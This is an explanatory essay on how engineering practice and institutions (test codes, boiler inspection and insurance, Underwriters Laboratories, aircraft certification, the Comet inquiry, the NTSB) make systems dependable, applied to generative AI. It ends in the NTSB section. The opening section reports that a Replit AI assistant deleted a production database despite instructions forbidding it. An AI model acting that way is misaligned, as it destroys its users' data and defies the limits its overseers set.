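# How engineering practice and institutions make generative AI dependable

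## What dependability means and which steps produce it

A system is dependable when its users can justifiably rely on its service. Engineers use the word for boilers, airliners and computer programs. Many such systems failed often when they were new, and engineers, insurers and governments needed decades to make them fail less, or do less damage when they did. Generative AI, which produces text, images or program code on request, raises the same problem. People already use it for serious work, but it still makes mistakes that its makers cannot rule out.

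Most generative AI that writes text or code uses a large language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. Its developer sets these numbers by training the program on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a request, the program computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Nobody writes out the rules by which it answers, so an inspector cannot read them as an engineer reads a drawing.

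The program normally picks each token with a random draw, so the same question can get different answers. Operators can set the temperature to zero, which makes the program always take the most probable token, but answers still vary. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced the main cause to changes in how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add. The resulting tiny difference may change which token is picked, and the rest of the answer can then change too. The company's engineers also found a way to keep the order fixed, though it makes the program slower.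 Fixing the order makes wrong answers repeatable, which helps engineers find the cause but does not correct the answers.

An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can take actions over many steps. For example, it might search a company's files, edit a program, run it and then edit it again. An agent's mistake may change something before anyone has a chance to catch it, as they might with a mistake in a chatbot's text. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists modifying code and managing databases among the jobs that agents now do. It also cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database (one in live use) despite instructions forbidding it.

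### Reliability, safety and security

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives two definitions of dependability. The older one is the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Because the trust must be justified, a machine that has run for a month without trouble is not dependable in this sense if nobody has grounds to expect a second month. The other definition is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Every system fails sometimes, so applying this definition requires someone to decide how frequent and how severe failures may be.

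Dependability covers several properties, three of which matter most here. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require, without failure, over a stated period or number of tasks and under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from intolerable harm. Security is protection against threats, including people who try to misuse the system or break into it.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring breaks may often delay trains, which makes it unreliable, but it doesn't cause collisions. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. An agent that completes 99 office tasks correctly and deletes the customer records on the hundredth is unsafe, even though many managers would be content with a 99% success rate from a new tool. Rabanser and colleagues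 leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the one disaster among the many successes.

A program can also be reliable without being secure, though this difference is less visible. For example, a program may copy whatever a user types into a fixed-size space in memory without checking the length. It can run for years without a failure because ordinary users type input that fits. Normal use never reveals the weakness, but a skilled attacker can send an input that is far too long and take control of the machine.

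### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish faults from failures because the remedies differ. A fault is a defect in the system, while a failure is an occasion on which the system does not deliver the required service. Avižienis and colleagues place errors between the two. An error is the part of the system's internal state that has gone wrong and may lead to a failure. A fault can lie dormant for years until an input or condition activates it. Many errors never reach the user because the program overwrites the bad value or a backup takes over.

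The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, went through the whole sequence in under a minute. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the trouble began in the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement, whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One instruction converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The project partners had identified seven variables at risk of overflowing in such conversions but protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload under a target of 80% and partly because they believed the other three could never grow large enough to matter.

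The engineers' assumption that the number would always fit was correct for Ariane 4. Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory and gained horizontal speed much faster, and about 37 seconds after ignition the number became too large. The inertial reference unit's processor then shut down, as its specification required. The main computer interpreted the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. The unprotected conversion was the fault, the meaningless attitude data was an error, and the loss of the rocket was the failure. The calculation that overflowed served no purpose after lift-off, but engineers had kept it running because an earlier Ariane needed it during countdown holds.

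The rocket carried a second, identical unit for emergencies, but this backup had already stopped for the same reason during the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together for one shared reason. Duplicating a component does not protect against it. Suppose that each of two units fails once in 1,000 flights. If they fail independently, both fail on the same flight about once in a million. If one design fault causes all the failures, both fail about once in 1,000 flights, as often as a single unit would. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed the programme's habit of guarding only against random hardware breakdowns, for which an identical spare works well.

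Using separately designed components reduces the risk that they will fail from a common cause, though separate teams can make the same omission. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) maintains a database of common-cause events at the country's commercial nuclear plants with Idaho National Laboratory. The same risk arises when one language model checks another's work, because two models trained on similar text may miss the same errors.

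### Operational profile and oracle

Ariane's software worked on one rocket and caused the loss of another, though nobody had made it worse. A system's reliability depends on how people use it, so a reliability figure means little without a description of that use. This description is called the operational profile, the probability distribution of the tasks and conditions that a system meets in real use. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) showed developers how to draw one up and use it to direct their testing.

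The arithmetic is simple. Let P(x) be the probability that the next task is x, and F(x) the probability that the system fails on x. Then

Probability of failure on the next task = Σ P(x) · F(x),

where the sum runs over all the tasks that might come up. For a conventional program in a fixed state, F(x) is either 0 or 1. For a language model it can lie anywhere in between, since the same request may succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday.

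Counting faults is therefore a poor way to judge a system. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many.

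The same reasoning applies to people who share one language model. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user with nine tasks like those in the first test for every one like those in the second could expect about 87% correct answers, while a user with the reverse mix could expect about 59%. A published score averaged over a different mix of tasks may not match either user's accuracy.

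All of this requires someone to be able to tell a failure from a success. The procedure for deciding whether an output is a failure is called the oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to the computer scientist William Howden in 1978. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle can simply multiply each number by itself and compare the results. A crash is just as easy to recognise. But much software has no complete specification to check against, and when automatic methods can't decide, a person has to judge the output.

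It is often hard to judge whether a language model's output is correct. There is no formula for tact, so two reasonable readers may disagree about whether a letter to an angry customer is tactful. Even when a right answer exists, a reviewer can miss a fluent wrong one. If a test oracle (the method used to judge outputs) misses one failure in five, it will measure a true failure rate of 10% as 8%, and running more tests with the same oracle will only make the wrong figure look more precise.

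### A task of 100 steps

Agents add a problem of plain multiplication. Suppose that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and that a task takes 100 steps, every one of which has to be right. If the steps are independent, meaning that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of finishing without error is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

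An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Cutting the error rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1% per step, therefore reduces failures from nearly two tasks in three to one in ten. To finish 99% of such tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.99% of its steps right. Errors would then be so rare that testers would need tens of thousands of trial steps to see more than a handful.

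Independence is a strong assumption. As Zhao points out, a model's earlier responses affect the prompts that follow, so assessors have to justify the assumption. If errors cluster, an agent can finish far more tasks without error than the formula predicts. An agent that gets every step right in 98 of 100 tasks, and half the steps wrong in the other two, still averages 99% per step, but the formula predicts that it will finish only 37% of its tasks without error. But the formula overestimates success on long tasks if accuracy falls as a task goes on and the average comes from short tasks.

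The calculation also leaves out error correction. If the agent, or a person watching it, catches and corrects nine of every ten errors, 99% reliability per step effectively becomes 99.9%. The 37% figure is therefore not a forecast for any particular product. The calculation also treats all errors alike, whether they are misplaced commas or deleted databases. Still, Rabanser and colleagues found across 15 models that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in measured reliability.

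### From good engineering to outside checks

Avižienis and colleagues group the ways to make a system more dependable into four broad kinds. Engineers can prevent faults, remove them, design the system to tolerate them, or estimate how many remain and what they will do. Customers don't see this work and often can't tell whether the maker did it. Avižienis and colleagues also define trust as accepted dependence, and add that the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling, much like that of a family living next to a factory boiler. Over the past two centuries, societies have added further steps, each of which addresses a different problem.

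- Written test standards deal with makers and buyers who mean different things by "safe" or "strong enough", by fixing both the requirement and the way to measure it.
- Certification helps a buyer who cannot judge quality, because an authorised body states formally that the product, organisation or person meets the standard.
- Independent inspection guards against makers and owners who would rather pass their own equipment than stop to repair it.
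- Insurance addresses the owner for whom carelessness costs nothing until the day of the accident, since an insurer who expects to pay for the damage can charge more for bad risks or refuse them.
- Incident investigation and reporting counter the maker or operator who hides a failure, and let everybody else with the same machine learn from it before it happens to them, including from near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.
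- Professional duties protect the public when an employer presses an engineer to cut corners, by making the engineer personally answerable for the work.

Each step depends on the others, and a weak one can undo the rest. The supplier of Ariane's measuring unit followed the specification it received, and testers checked the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what they expected the flight to demand. But the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification, so nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. It took people from outside the project team to establish this, six weeks after the rocket was lost. The board also asked engineers to reverse their usual assumption and treat software as faulty until the best available methods show it to be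 correct.

Professional duties have a different limit, because licensing individual engineers does little about faults that come from an organisation's incompetence. Avižienis and colleagues treat incompetence faults as a separate class, and they note that recognising one may take a board of inquiry or a court. Their main example is the failed attempt to replace the ageing air traffic control systems of the United States, which wasted $1.5 billion. They attribute the failure to an organisation that lacked the competence for the job.

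## Steam boilers and electrical goods: inspection, insurance and test codes, 1830–1920

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. Boilers often burst in the first half of the nineteenth century, and much of the modern system of inspection, insurance and test codes grew out of efforts to prevent these explosions.

James Watt's engines used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and Watt opposed higher pressures because he thought them too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, other inventors built high-pressure engines, which gave more power for less money. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson retells this history as a lesson for software engineers in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (IEEE PSES *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). In her account, engineers quickly learned how steam behaves in an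 engine's cylinder but knew little about what happened in the boiler. They also designed their safety devices for careful operators, but the actual operators were poorly trained and could get more work out of an engine by overriding the devices. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

### The Franklin Institute experiments

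In February 1830 a boiler on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* burst at Memphis, Tennessee, and killed perhaps 60 people. Congress asked the Treasury to investigate such accidents, but steamboat owners refused to help. The Treasury then turned to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts that had already begun its own inquiry. The Institute asked for about $1,500. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the federal government had never before paid for private research.

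Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, supervised the work. His team built a glass boiler 14 inches long and an iron one three feet long, set in a brick furnace. Both had thermometers and water-level gauges. The team used the boilers to test the popular explanations one at a time.

Experiments by Bache's team contradicted three beliefs about why boilers exploded. Some people believed that the water in an overheated boiler broke up into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. The team showed that this does not happen. A reputable steam engineer held that water pumped into an overheated boiler flashed into steam and burst it. When the team tried this, the pressure fell, and the more water they added, the further it fell. Steamboat men on the western rivers thought that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The team took a boiler to an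 abandoned quarry and fed steam into it gradually, and it exploded.

Ordinary causes could explain a boiler explosion. A shell would burst if it was too weak for the pressure inside it, and repeated heating and cooling weakened any metal that the water did not cover. This explanation helped later lawmakers because inspectors can measure strength, pressure and water level.

The team also found a weakness in the fusible plug, a common safety device made of an alloy that melts and lets steam escape when a boiler gets too hot. Steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy, which changed its melting point. Bache enclosed the alloy in a metal tube to prevent this. A separate group under the chemist Walter Johnson built a machine to measure the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures.

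The results reached Congress in 1836 and 1837, but few people on the rivers read them. The Institute's report had a print run of only 500 copies outside the Institute's journal. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report that included long extracts from the Institute's.

### The steamboat acts of 1838 and 1852

The Institute recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. The House of Representatives did not act until after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing more than 150 people. In July, the U.S. Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of steamboat passengers, which required every boiler to be inspected at least once every six months.

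The 1838 Act did not prescribe any test. The inspector had only to give his opinion on whether the boiler was "sound and fit for use". The boat's owner paid him five dollars for it, his only income from the work, so he had good reason to keep owners happy. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the inspections as often perfunctory when they were not fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn little by looking at a boiler without putting it under pressure. Under the Act, negligent crews also faced up to ten years' hard labour, and courts had to presume negligence when a boiler burst. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

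In August 1852 the U.S. Congress set up a much stricter safety system for passenger steamers. The government now paid the inspectors. Once a year they filled each high-pressure boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the working level. Makers of boiler plate had to stamp every plate with their name and the quality of the iron. Anyone who deliberately weighed down a safety valve faced a $200 penalty and up to 18 months in prison. Inspectors also licensed the engineers who ran the machinery and could revoke a licence for negligence.

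The 1852 Act also dealt with low water. On older boats the main engine drove the water pumps, so the pumps stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept burning. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The Act required owners to keep the water at least four inches above the flues (the hot tubes running through the boiler), whether or not the boat was moving.

One of the new system's devices, the Evans safety guard, was a failure. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how the Treasury put this patented alarm, which relied on a fusible alloy, on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. It apparently worked badly, and the boats' engineers hated it. Their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s.

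To find out whether the laws made travel safer, Langlois and colleagues divided explosions and deaths by the distance passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers. The table averages their yearly rates over four periods.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | 54 | 390 |
| 1831–1838 | 20 | 208 |
| 1839–1852, under the first Act | 9.3 | 88 |
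| 1853–1860, under the second Act | 2.3 | 28 |

The rate was already falling before Congress acted, so anyone comparing only neighbouring rows would credit both laws, whether or not they had worked. Langlois and colleagues used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to allow for the passage of time, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. They found no detectable effect from the 1838 Act. After the 1852 Act, explosions per person-mile were about 65% lower than expected from the other factors.

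They also projected the earlier trend forward, as if the 1852 Act had never passed. The projection gave 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles for 1853 and 3.7 for 1860, while the actual rate was 2.2 in both years. The Act seems to have saved many lives in its first years, but by 1860 the trend alone would have brought most of the improvement.

Comparing single years can be very misleading, because legislators often act after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be better whatever they do. Deaths per person-mile fell by 78% between 1838 and 1839, just after Congress passed its weak first law, but 1838 was the year the steamboat *Moselle* exploded.

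Mechanics had been improving the boats all along. In the years just before 1852, owners adopted pumps that ran independently of the main engine, clearer glass water gauges and boiler ends of wrought iron instead of cast iron. Some of this progress is hard to separate from the effect of the law. The 1852 Act required steam gauges, for example, and inventors took out about 30 patents for them between 1850 and 1860, after almost none before.

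The historian John Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), argued that an unregulated system failed until better laws replaced it. Langlois and colleagues think that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. This is difficult to prove because, by their own dates, the research became widely available in 1849, only three years before the Act, so both would have taken effect at nearly the same time.

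### Hartford Steam Boiler and the insurer's inspector

The 1852 Act did not cover boilers in factories or locomotives. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* called the existing supervision of factory boilers so inefficient "as almost to amount to nothing". By then a private company, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, had started selling insurance and inspection together.

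The insurer paid for inspections because they could save it money. If an explosion would cost the company $20,000 and a boiler has a 1 in 500 chance of exploding in a year, the company will pay out an average of $40 a year. If regular inspection cuts the chance to 1 in 2,000, the average falls to $10, so inspection saves money as long as it costs less than $30 a year. The company could also refuse to insure an owner who would not make repairs. But its incentive to prevent injuries was incomplete, because an injured worker cost it money only if the policy covered the injury.

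Insurance also brought together information that no single factory owner could have gathered. The company's magazine, The Locomotive, regularly published what its inspectors found. A summary in January 1890 listed 8,746 defects, 681 of them dangerous. The defects included corroded metal, cracked plates, overloaded safety valves and boilers without a pressure gauge.

The company recorded 170 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881). *Steam*, a handbook by the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, lists 198 explosions for 1887, with 652 people killed or badly hurt. According to Leveson, boiler explosions killed 383 Americans in 1905.

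These totals do not show that insurance failed, because American industry used many more boilers in 1905 than in 1880. Comparing insured with uninsured boilers would be better, but it would still be biased because insurers turn away the worst boilers. The insured ones would therefore explode less often even if inspectors never found a defect in them.

Britain had 14 deaths from boiler explosions in 1905. The United States, with about twice as many people, had a death rate per head more than ten times as high. Leveson attributes the difference to the high standards that Britain enforced in the late nineteenth century. Private associations in Britain had been inspecting their members' boilers since the 1850s, and a law of 1882 provided for an official inquiry into explosions. The comparison is good evidence for the British system as a whole, but it can't separate the effects of inspections,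 inquiries and differences in the boilers.

Boiler explosions had many causes. In *On Steam Boiler Explosions*, the British engineer Edward Marten classified 1,046 of them. He attributed 137 to excessive pressure, often from a wedged or overweighted safety valve, 125 to faulty construction or neglected repairs, 119 to the collapse of internal tubes and 114 mainly to low water. Eliminating any one of these causes would have prevented less than 15% of the explosions.

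### Brockton and the ASME Code

In March 1905 a boiler explosion levelled the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes C. E. Roberts, a manager at Hartford Steam Boiler, who saw no sign of carelessness and blamed a defect "that was impossible to discover".

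Engineers came to blame a hidden crack in the boiler's seam. Boiler makers often rolled a plate into a cylinder, overlapped its edges and riveted them together. Such a shell is not perfectly round, so it bends slightly at the seam whenever the pressure rises or falls. Over the years a crack can grow between the overlapping edges, where no inspector can see it. A different kind of seam could solve this problem, but more frequent inspections would not have.

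A five-person Board of Boiler Rules drafted a short set of rules for Massachusetts. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* mentions among them a limit of 25 psi for cast-iron boilers and requirements for rivets and plugs. Manufacturers complained of "needless government interference", but the state passed its boiler law in 1907. Other states and cities began writing their own rules, and a manufacturer selling across the country might have to build the same boiler in several ways. In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company himself, proposed a uniform code. A former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the code committee, and ASME involved manufacturers, users and government agencies in the work. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, had 114 pages.

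The Code started with the metal. Steelmakers had to test samples of their plate and stamp it with its tensile strength, the pull per square inch at which it breaks. The designer could then work out how thick the boiler's wall had to be. Pressure inside a cylinder pushes its two halves apart, and the metal on either side holds them together. Balancing these forces, and adding a margin for safety, gives

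t = (P × R × F) / (S × E)

where t is the thickness in inches, P the working pressure, R the inside radius, F the safety factor, S the tensile strength of the steel and E the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the solid plate's. The Code set F at 5 for new boilers, so the calculated bursting pressure had to be five times the working pressure.

Take a factory boiler 60 inches across that is to work at 125 psi. Its radius is 30 inches. Suppose that the steel breaks at 55,000 psi and that the seam is 85% as strong as the plate. Then

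t = (125 × 30 × 5) / (55,000 × 0.85) ≈ 0.40 inches

and the maker would choose the next thicker plate on sale. Doubling either the pressure or the diameter would double the required thickness.

The 1852 Act allowed 110 psi in a new boiler 42 inches across with walls a quarter of an inch thick, and it did not account separately for the strength of the seam. If the iron also broke at 55,000 psi and an overlapped seam had 70% of the plate's strength, the same arithmetic gives a bursting pressure of about 458 psi and a safety factor of 4.2. The ASME Code required a larger safety factor and banned overlapped lengthwise seams in shells more than 36 inches across. In those larger shells, the plate edges had to meet, with riveted strips covering the joint inside and out, which kept the shell round.

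After building the boiler, the manufacturer had to test it with water at one and a half times the working pressure, or about 188 psi in the example above. Water hardly compresses, so it stores far less energy than steam, and a shell that gives way during the test usually leaks instead of exploding. *Steam* cites an estimate that a plain boiler at 100 psi holds enough energy to throw itself more than three and a half miles into the air.

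A badly weakened boiler can pass the test. One with a safety factor of 5 could lose 70% of its strength and still hold one and a half times its working pressure. The test catches gross mistakes, but it can't show that a small crack will stay small. The Code therefore also required an inspector to examine the boiler during construction. The manufacturer then stamped the boiler with ASME's symbol, so a buyer or an inspector in another state could see which rules it met.

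The inspector could work for a state, a city or an insurance company. Massachusetts still uses insurance company inspectors. A draft of the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR* (2017) defines an authorised inspector as an insurance company employee with a state certificate of competency. Unlike the inspector of 1838, who was paid by the owner, this inspector works for a company that may have to pay if the boiler explodes.

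### What else lowered the toll

ASME could not make anyone follow its Code. States and cities made it compulsory one by one, over many years. During those years, steelmakers produced more uniform plate, and designers learned to build boilers from many narrow tubes, which hold less water and do less damage when one bursts. Electric motors allowed many factories to shut down their boilers and buy power instead.

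Scrapping boilers lowers the number of deaths without making the remaining boilers any safer. If a state has 10,000 boilers and ten explode each year, scrapping half of them at random will reduce the explosions to five, but the yearly risk for each remaining boiler will still be one in 1,000. To judge the Code, an investigator would need to compare explosions per boiler in use in states that adopted it early and similar states that adopted it late.

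The Code required tested steel and stronger seams, so part of its effect came through better steel and better design. Without it, careful manufacturers might have made the same changes, but they would have had to compete with others who sold cheaper, weaker boilers. The Code deserves credit for spreading good practice to those competitors, though engineers had worked out much of it before 1914.

### Electrical goods and fire insurance

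Electric light brought fire insurers a similar problem in the 1880s and 1890s. Bad insulation or an overloaded wire could set a building on fire, and neither the owner nor the insurer could tell a safe fitting from a dangerous one by looking at it. Boiler insurers could send someone to examine each boiler, but nobody could examine every switch and lamp holder.

William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, went to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair for insurers. In 1894, with money from insurance organisations, he opened a small testing laboratory there, later named Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Manufacturers submitted samples, and the engineers tried to make them overheat, spark or burn under set conditions. Insurers received lists of the products that passed. UL later labelled the goods and sent inspectors to the factories, because a manufacturer could switch to cheaper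 parts after its sample had passed.

Even a well-made switch can start a fire if an electrician connects it to the wrong wire. The National Electrical Code of 1897 set rules for installation, such as how much current a wire of a given size could carry and where a circuit needed a fuse. Several conflicting sets of wiring rules were then in use in the United States, and insurers, electrical companies and architects agreed on the Code as a single set. The insurers' national board published it, and cities wrote it into their building laws.

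The laboratory and the wiring rules supported each other. An inspector visiting a new building could check the wiring against the Code and look for fittings on the approved list, without testing anything himself. If the building failed inspection, the insurer could charge more or refuse cover, and in many cities the owner was also breaking the law. Manufacturers therefore had a commercial reason to submit their products for testing even where no law required it. But approval mainly concerned fire and electric shock, so a lamp could pass and still give poor light.

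A fair estimate of how much these measures helped would have to compare buildings of the same kind and age, with and without approved wiring. Counting electrical fires before and after 1897 would not show the effect, because homes and factories were installing electricity so quickly that the number of fires could rise while the risk in each building fell. The estimate would also have to include fires from every kind of lighting, since electric lamps replaced gas and oil lamps, which also started fires.

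## Aircraft: certification, accident investigation and confidential reports, 1926 to today

American steamboat owners had refused to help the government investigate explosions, but the aircraft industry asked for federal rules. Its leaders believed that the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without them. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. According to the Federal Aviation Administration, today's US regulator, the Act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, issue airworthiness certificates for aircraft and investigate accidents. It also required him to foster air commerce, so the same department had to promote aviation, regulate it and investigate its accidents.

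The department's new Aeronautics Branch had too few people to analyse every aircraft. It offered makers a type certificate, which approves a design once so that later copies only have to match it. *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate* describes the procedure. The maker submitted drawings, a description of the engine and a stress analysis signed by the responsible engineer. If the government approved the design, an inspector checked that the aircraft matched it, and pilots then flew the aircraft. Every three months the maker had to swear that every aircraft built under the certificate matched the approved design.

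The first certificate went to the Buhl Airster, a three-seat biplane, on 29 March 1927, and the branch issued 20 more that year. Certificates were optional, but a maker without one had to put every aircraft through the same analysis and tests. The National Academies trace the FAA's current certification process to the 1926 Act.

### The Model 299 and the checklist

Certifying an aircraft does not ensure that its pilots will remember how to operate it. On 30 October 1935 Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio, climbed too steeply, stalled and crashed. The army pilot, Ployer Hill, and Boeing's test pilot, Leslie Tower, died of their injuries.

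According to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935), a board of officers found no failure in the structure or engines. The elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose, was still locked. On older aircraft, crews locked these surfaces on the ground with pieces of wood with a red streamer. The Model 299 instead had an internal lock that nobody could see from outside.

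The lock held the elevator slightly up, which made little difference on the runway. In the air, the force on the elevator grew with the square of the speed and pushed the nose higher and higher. When the pilot pushed the control column forward, small tabs on the elevator moved and made the problem worse. The board thought it unlikely that any pilot would discover the lock in time. A survivor quoted by the Air Force Historical Foundation said that neither he nor Hill had released the lock, though the board could not rule out a jammed mechanism.

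The Air Corps responded with written checklists for take-off, flight and landing. Typically one crew member reads out each item and another confirms it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013) describes several forerunners, including a British squadron's instructions of 1918, but air forces had generally expected pilots to memorize such procedures.

The magazine credits the checklist with saving thousands of lives. This is plausible, but nobody compared similar crews with and without one, and aircraft were improving in many other ways. Crews can also skip the list. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit missed the checklist item for the wing flaps and took off without extending them. The warning system that should have alerted them had no power. The plane crashed, killing 156 people.

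### The Comet, from wreckage to new rules

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. It cruised at about twice the height of other airliners, so its cabin had to hold about 50% more pressure than usual. The cabin expanded slightly on every flight and contracted on landing. Repeated loading can crack metal even when each load is far too small to break it, a process called fatigue.

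British rules required a cabin to withstand twice its working pressure. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times the working pressure. The company and its regulator, the Air Registration Board, believed a cabin that survived a test at double pressure would not fail from fatigue in service. In 1953 the company also pressurised a test section about 18,000 times before it cracked at a window corner, and the company expected a Comet to make only about 10,000 flights.

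On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped its Comet services, and a committee of engineers listed possible causes and modified the aircraft to deal with them. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause. The Air Registration Board told the minister that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested", and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples at a similar point in its climb, killing 21 people. The government then withdrew the Comet's certificate.

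The Royal Navy was already searching the seabed off Elba with underwater television, which nobody had used for this purpose before. By the end of August its ships had recovered about 70% of the aircraft. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, pieced the wreckage together and ran experiments to work out what had broken first.

In April the laboratory's director, Arnold Hall, decided to test a complete cabin. His engineers put another Comet in a tank, filled the tank and the cabin with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of each flight. Like boiler testers, they used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. This Comet had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After the equivalent of 1,830 more, the cabin split at the corner of an escape-hatch window, where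 the metal showed signs of fatigue.

The total of 3,060 flights was far below the expected 10,000, but the Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 and the Naples aircraft 900. Investigators attributed the gap to natural variation between structures built to the same drawings. Experience suggested that the longest-lived might last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, doubted that two aircraft would both fail so early if 3,000 flights was about average, but he could not suggest another cause.

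The tank test showed that fatigue could destroy a Comet, but not that it had done so off Elba. The wreckage gave stronger evidence. Farnborough's engineers reasoned that a bursting cabin would have thrown some pieces clear, so they asked for a search further back along the flight path. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue at a bolt hole beside a window for a radio aerial. Paint marks on the wings showed that pieces of the cabin had hit them while the wings were still whole, so the cabin had burst first. The engine maker swung a running engine like a pendulum and reproduced the damage to the Comet's engines, which suggested that the engines had been damaged in the break-up and had not caused it.

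De Havilland's own fatigue test was misleading because its engineers used a cabin section that they had already loaded to twice the working pressure. That earlier strength test had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which lowered the stress there under normal pressure and made the section last longer than a new airliner's cabin would. Measurements at Farnborough put the stress at the window's edge at about 43,000 pounds per square inch. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but as an average over a wider area. The court did not blame the company, which had followed what was then good practice.

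In February 1955 the government told Parliament that it accepted all of the court's recommendations (Hansard 1955). The British rule of July 1956, quoted in Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, required fatigue tests on a complete cabin not already used for strength tests.

American regulators drew a different lesson, and in 1956 a new US rule let designers choose a fail-safe structure, in which the remaining parts carry the load after one breaks. Designers had previously relied on a safe-life approach, retiring a structure before cracks were likely. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) explains that a fail-safe structure should survive until inspectors can easily see the damage. But designers who chose this option did not have to run a full-scale fatigue test, according to the FAA's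 *Fuselage Structural Integrity Forum* (2011).

The rules changed again after more accidents. In 1977 a supposedly fail-safe Boeing 707 lost part of its tail to a fatigue crack. From 1978 makers of new designs had to show that inspectors could find and repair a crack before it became dangerous. In 1988 many small cracks joined up on an old Boeing 737, and part of its cabin roof tore off in flight. In 1998 the FAA responded to this kind of cracking by requiring evidence from full-scale fatigue tests, more than 40 years after the Comet had shown their value.

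### The National Transportation Safety Board

The Comet inquiry was a special court for one set of accidents, but the United States has a permanent investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). People who propose a similar body for AI often use it as their model. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress created the board inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it fully separate in 1974. Congress reasoned that the investigator should not answer to the department, because an accident may expose mistakes by the department's own regulators.

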